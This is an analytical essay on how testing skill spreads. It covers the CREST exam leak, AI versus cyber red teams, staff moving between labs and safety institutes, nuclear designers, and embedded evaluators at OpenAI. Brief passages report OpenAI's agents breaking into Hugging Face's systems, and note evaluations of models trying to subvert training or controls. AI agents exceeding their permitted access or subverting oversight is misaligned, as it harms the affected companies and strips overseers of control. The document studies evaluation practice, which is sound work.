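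According to NCC Group (2021), the inquiry found no evidence that the company had known about or condoned this behaviour, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. Muncaster writes that NCC Group employees posted the files online, but PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* reports that nobody established who posted them. PortSwigger's account fits CREST's findings better, because those findings concern who made the notes rather than who posted them.

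CREST kept the investigator's full report confidential to protect the people who spoke to him, according to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021), so outsiders can't check how he investigated whether anyone had an unfair advantage. Former NCC Group staff told The Register that candidates were shown marked copies, according to Vumetric's *CREST president Ian Glover to retire after 13 years* (2021). That would suggest a wider practice than CREST found, but the staff were unnamed.

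CREST told its members that it had retired the leaked parts of its examinations between June 2018 and July 2020, according to Vumetric's *CREST* (2020). If the notes dated from 2012 to 2014, some of the tasks may have stayed in use for four years or more after someone wrote them down.

### What a walkthrough does to a practical examination

A hypothetical examination shows how much damage such notes could do. It has ten tasks, and candidates must solve seven to pass. A weak candidate solves half of the tasks she hasn't seen before, and a competent one solves 80 per cent. Both can solve any task they have a walkthrough for.

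| Candidate | Chance of passing with no walkthroughs | Chance of passing with walkthroughs for four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 17% | 66% |
| Competent | 88% | 98% |

If half of the candidates are weak, about 16 per cent of those who pass without walkthroughs are weak. If everyone has walkthroughs, the share rises to 40 per cent, and employers can rely much less on the certificate.

The leak might not show in the scores. Suppose a company sends 40 candidates, half of them weak, and 5 of the weak ones have the notes. The company can expect about two extra passes, which is no more than the number of passes would vary by chance between groups of 40. CREST's finding of no anomalies in the results is therefore weak evidence that nobody benefited.

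A candidate who follows a walkthrough types the same commands as an expert and gets the same trophy without having found the way in. A walkthrough records the solution to one task but not the skill of solving new ones. An examination that keeps its tasks for years gradually stops distinguishing candidates who have that skill from those who followed a walkthrough, even though they all still perform every step on a working machine.

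Confidentiality agreements slow the leaking of exam content, but they conflict with good teaching. Someone who has just taken an exam is the best person to tell a trainee what to practise, and she may not notice when her advice starts to reveal what was on it. CREST's president, Ian Glover, acknowledged that members needed clearer guidance on acceptable training, and CREST began asking them to make declarations about their training material. Changing machine names and passwords would defeat only the crudest notes, because a candidate who knows which kind of weakness to look for has much less left to do. Examiners therefore need new tasks, which cost money.

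### AI red teams and cyber red teams

Cyber red teams imitate particular attackers against a whole organisation, using methods developed over decades. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cyber red-teaming. They cite a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. All of the AI papers and none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. None of the AI papers reported agreeing terms with the client beforehand, scanning the system or attacking its ordinary software.

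| | Cyber red teams | AI red teams |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of the test | Formal rules of engagement | No settled procedures |
| Imitating an attacker | Structured models of who might attack and how | Often missing |
| Reporting flaws | Established process for telling the people affected | Little agreed practice |
| Cause of a typical flaw | An isolated mistake that testers can usually trace | Often unclear, even after the attack works |
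| Typical remedy | A small change to the code | Often no known fix |

The contrast isn't absolute. Sinha and colleagues point out that Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix either. The review is also better evidence of what researchers publish than of what teams do, since a company's red team may agree terms with a client without publishing them.

They mainly argue that attackers take the easiest route, whether it goes through the model or the software around it. This is convincing for a product such as a customer-service chatbot with access to a database. Opponents reply that AI differs in kind from ordinary software, and that a cybersecurity framework would impose the wrong structure while the field is changing rapidly. Their objection is stronger for elicitation, because someone measuring whether a model could help make a weapon isn't trying to break into a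 system, and experience with firewalls would be of little help.

Existing penetration testing certificates don't show that a tester can test AI models. CREST lists a Certified Red Team Specialist and a Certified Red Team Manager, but no examination in AI. Its summary of the infrastructure syllabus covers topics from databases to door locks but doesn't mention language models. An AI red team could still use the parts of these schemes that deal with scope, records and reports, because those don't depend on what the team is attacking.

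Anyone assessing a certificate in AI red-teaming should first find out whether candidates have to attack a live model. A multiple-choice exam can show that candidates know what a jailbreak is, but not that they can find one. If the model is a commercial one, its developer may change it between candidates. A frozen copy would give everyone the same test, but walkthroughs for it could spread, as the CREST notes did.

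Proof of success would also need a different form. An OSCP candidate who has read the secret file has clearly broken in, and an examiner can repeat her steps. A jailbreak that works 30 per cent of the time would usually fail on an examiner's first attempt, and would have a 17 per cent chance of failing five times in a row. Examiners would have to ask candidates how often each attack succeeds, then run it enough times to check.

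## Staff movement between AI labs and safety institutes

Employers can't yet rely on certificates to identify people who test AI models well, so they usually hire someone who has practised the skill elsewhere. Many of the most practised people work, or used to work, at the companies whose models need testing. Hiring them may be the fastest way to spread the skill, but a safety institute then depends on people who have friends at the company they evaluate and perhaps own shares in it.

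### People who changed employers

Before she founded METR, Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI on alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK's AISI. Jade Leung, who became AISI's chief technology officer, had worked on OpenAI's governance team.

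People have also moved from safety organizations to AI labs. Elizabeth Kelly directed the US institute when it made its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. She later joined Anthropic. Tomek Korbak went to OpenAI from AISI, and Mikita Balesni went there from Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers.

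These careers don't prove that anyone carried testing skill from one employer to another. Leung had worked on governance, and Christiano and Irving had written mainly about how people could supervise very capable models, which is a different subject from getting a high score from a model with a scaffold. In Collins's laser study, go-betweens who had never built a laser could not teach others to build one. A former lab employee may still be useful in other ways, because she knows whom to call and may notice when a company's answer leaves something out.

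Counting each institute's staff by former employer would show how many people came from AI labs, but not what skills they brought. To measure those skills, an institute could give its team a password-locked model before and after a recruit arrives, with the same budget and tools, and compare how much of the hidden ability the team recovers. It would also need to test a second team without a new recruit, because the first team might improve through practice alone.

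The known moves also involve a small group of people. Christiano, Irving and Barnes all did alignment research at OpenAI, so former colleagues helped to lead evaluation organisations on both sides of the Atlantic. If they learned the same habits there, hiring one another's staff would spread those habits without exposing any faults in them.

### How long it took to train a weapons designer

Nuclear weapons design is an older example of a secretive craft with few practitioners. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi studied how much of it depended on knowledge that people carried in their heads in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995; reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996). They interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories about how they worked, avoiding classified matters.

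Nuclear weapons designers said that a newcomer with a background in relevant physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s, the United States had about 50 good designers by one estimate and about 70 by another. Newcomers learned by working beside senior colleagues, who also reviewed their proposals, often harshly. One designer estimated that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full test. Another tried to write the craft down in a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

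Some of these designers were campaigning against a ban on nuclear tests, and saying that nothing could replace experienced judgment helped their case. But MacKenzie and Spinardi found that colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny the role of such judgment. Nor did the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have been expected to argue that their programs were enough.

The two sociologists also compared the countries that had built a weapon.

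| Country | From start to first test | Contact with people who had already succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–45 | None possible |
| Soviet Union | 1945–49 | A spy's documents, but no experienced staff |
| United Kingdom | 1947–52 | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955–60 | None with weapons designers |
| China | about 1955–64 | Two Soviet designers who told their hosts very little |

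Every later nuclear weapons programme took longer than the first, even though its staff knew from the start that a weapon could be built. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that each country had to reinvent much of the craft. The table gives less support to the idea that moving people saves time. Britain had by far the most personal contact, yet it took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which worked from documents. But Britain also had less money, and other parts of its government were slow to release skilled staff. All these countries also had to produce the nuclear material, so the dates can't show how long designing the weapon alone would have taken.

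Britain's atomic programme shows how limited one employee's knowledge can be. The British scientists at Los Alamos had worked in many parts of the laboratory, but not in every part. They could describe the finished product and list its components, but they often didn't know how to make them. In 1944, planners expected a postwar atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons. A researcher who leaves an AI company will likewise know her own team's work well and other teams' work only by hearsay. If she ran biology tests, she may never have learned which settings preserve the model's reasoning in a long hacking task.

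Access to documents didn't make up for poor relations between laboratories. When Livermore opened in 1952 as the second American weapons laboratory, its cleared staff could read what Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon, and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Livermore's first three tests disappointed, and it began to earn trust as a design laboratory only in 1956. This slow start was partly due to its decision not to copy Los Alamos's designs.

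### What happened when testing stopped

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the knowledge could disappear because skills decay without practice. If laboratories stopped designing and testing for, say, two generations, nobody would be left to train newcomers. Drawings and computer programs would survive, but anyone using them would have to work out again what the old designers had never written down.

There had already been a hint of this during a three-year voluntary pause in testing that began in 1958. Designers came to rely on and trust computer programs more, especially after some senior colleagues left. When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. When 22 current and retired members of Los Alamos met in 1993 to discuss the laboratory's future, one said the "scary part" was that plenty of people would be willing to certify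 weapons they had never tested. People who lose this kind of skill may become more confident because no test contradicts them.

The laboratories later tried to train people without full tests. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) found that training became longer and more formal after testing ended, so some of the craft could evidently be taught formally. This training was apparently not enough. *Weapons scientists need hands-on experience, panel says* (Kramer, 2016) reported that the co-chairs of a National Academies committee had told Congress that simulation alone could not qualify new designers, and that they wanted designers to build prototypes.

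AI evaluators have one advantage over the nuclear weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi studied. If a company withdrew an institute's access to its models, the institute's staff could still practise on models that anyone can download. But they would lose touch with whatever is peculiar to the newest closed models within months, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi considered skill being lost over generations.

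### When auditors join their clients

Accountants have long dealt with people moving between audit firms and the companies they audit. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had hired its chief accounting officer and other staff from its auditor, Arthur Andersen. An auditor who hopes for a job with a client may go easy on it, and one who has taken such a job knows how her former colleagues check the accounts and may still have their trust.

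Congress responded with a one-year cooling-off rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. An accounting firm may not audit a public company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer helped audit it as an employee of the firm during the year before the audit began. The person may take the job, but the firm then loses the client. The rule doesn't cover junior staff or people who move from the client to the auditor.

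Accounting researchers have found mixed evidence of harm when companies hire from their audit firm. Some saw signs of more aggressive accounting at companies that employed the firm's former partners. Others found no loss of quality when companies recruited finance executives from the firm. Neither kind of study can easily detect an auditor who softened a report hoping for a job offer but never got one.

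A similar rule would be more disruptive in AI evaluation. An elicitor who waits a year misses several generations of models, while most accounting rules stay the same over that time. It would also affect much smaller organisations. An accounting firm that loses one client has many others, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator barred from one of them would lose a large part of its work.

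Rules for public officials deal with a somewhat different problem. US federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government on specific matters they worked on, but it doesn't stop them from joining the company. A former government tester could therefore help a lab prepare for the tests she used to run, as long as she stayed out of the lab's dealings with her old institute. In Britain, the civil service can impose a waiting period or other conditions on departing officials.

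Some conflicts of interest affect a whole organisation. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first evaluator to work inside the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. The same objection was raised to Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron. Accenture may well do the job honestly, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether its business with Anthropic had influenced a favourable report.

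### The risk of an institute without lab experience

An institute could avoid most of these conflicts by hiring nobody from the labs, but its results might then be worthless. METR could not put a confident upper limit on the capabilities of OpenAI's first reasoning models, and it took OpenAI's own staff to find the settings that had lowered their model's score on ARC-AGI-3. An inexperienced institute could in good faith report a score far below what a model can do, and a government might rely on that score because the institute was independent.

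This is a good argument for having some lab experience on the team, but it doesn't follow that every gap requires a new employee. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a written guide for outside assessors on setting up its software. Such a guide can convey settings and known faults with little effort, but it can't cover faults the developer hasn't noticed or doesn't want to mention.

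Outsiders also find things that insiders miss. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes outside evaluators as bringing specialised knowledge and new ways to probe a model. One of the Chinese red-teamers warned that people who know how their colleagues trained a model become predictable. A team made up only of a lab's former staff might be very good at eliciting its models' capabilities but still miss the same things the lab does.

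A reasonable compromise would be for an institute to recruit from labs, make recruits sell their shares, and keep them off evaluations of their former employer for a year. Recruits could teach their colleagues during that year. If an institute had 12 new elicitors, three from each of four labs, nine could still work on any one lab's models. If all 12 came from the same lab, none could test that lab's models, so the rule only works if the institute recruits from several labs.

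### Sharing tests and results

Organisations can also share methods without moving staff. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had run their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic hoped the exercise would help establish best practices. Each company could see from the published results what the other's tests had found in its models, but would have learned less about how the other's staff had chosen the tests or decided which odd replies to pursue.

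The British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* reports that the company's later work with both governments, on capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse, led to concrete improvements in its systems. This is a company's account of its own partnerships, but it suggests that labs and institutes learn from each other.

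Sharing a result requires the least contact and probably teaches the least. The Glasgow physicists knew the Russian figures for sapphire long before Checkhov's visits helped them reproduce those figures.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators work inside the company they assess but are employed elsewhere. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting them and giving them access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

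The idea had been tried briefly that summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to investigate. They had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), or at most 18 working days between the three. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. A visit this short gives people little time to learn from each other, and the investigators also had to write a report.

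Two people familiar with Anthropic's and OpenAI's negotiations with evaluators told Reuters in October that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports.

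OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their training or controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run; a narrower scope than it had proposed |
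| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access will not be comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff, and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Security screening is reasonable, but it is odd for the company under examination to judge whether its examiners are independent.

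Apollo Research's team will spend about two person-years inside OpenAI, long enough to learn a good deal about how its staff run and interpret tests. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists among its subjects whether evaluations can bring out subversion, so the team will have to practise elicitation on models that few outsiders have used.

How much Apollo's staff learn will depend on whom they can talk to. OpenAI has approved a list of employees for them to meet. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that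 assessors may ask to meet people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Von Arx's objection matters especially for tacit skill, because insiders may not think to mention what an outsider most needs to know, as with Checkhov's short threads. An evaluator who has to name the person she wants to interview and explain why can fill the gaps she knows about, but she is less likely to overhear an engineer complain that a test harness is dropping messages again.

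The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's promise. That is a fair reading of the terms, though the pilots could still lead to something better, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Apollo may also explain publicly what it could not examine, which will help readers judge how far to trust its conclusions.

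OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, so AI evaluation now faces the question that Congress faced after Enron. Acquisitions raise the same question, and a rule about individual job offers wouldn't cover a client's offer to buy the whole firm. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

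### Pay and secrecy

Unlike government institutes and nonprofits, labs can offer shares. Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين* reports that in 2024 at least one former OpenAI employee said they had lost equity worth several times their family's net worth by refusing to sign a leaving agreement. Someone with that much equity at stake gives up a great deal by leaving for a public salary. An institute that trains a good elicitor also risks losing her to a lab as soon as she becomes useful, and then has to pay to train a replacement.

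Evaluators could pay staff more if they charged the labs more, but they would then depend on the companies they assess. Transluce protects its independence in this pilot by refusing payment, but must find money for salaries elsewhere. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluation needs a workable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). A levy on all the large developers, paid out by a body that none of them controls, would weaken the link between a favourable report and the next contract, but it would probably not close the pay gap.

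Confidentiality agreements limit what people can share after they move. OpenAI's leaving agreement also forbade former staff to criticise the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that in May 2024 OpenAI dropped the clauses that made former staff's shares depend on their silence. Removing those clauses doesn't free anyone to disclose trade secrets. A former employee can bring her patience and her suspicion of surprising scores to an institute, but if her best technique relies on an unpublished setting, she may be unable to tell her new colleagues about it.

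Evaluators sign such agreements too. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under one, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave METR access to internal models and then decided which non-public information it could disclose. METR's staff may therefore have learned things about running these models that they can't teach anyone outside METR.

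Labs have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters. They fear that evaluators will carry valuable methods to a rival. But an evaluator who sees how several labs run their models is best placed to notice when one lab is getting far less out of a model than it could. The ban would protect trade secrets, but it would also limit these comparisons, which are what make an outside evaluator most useful.

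In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Korbak and Balesni, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs will answer an embedded evaluator's questions cautiously and volunteer nothing. China's weapons scientists met similar reticence from their Soviet advisers, whom they remembered as "mute monks who would read but not speak".
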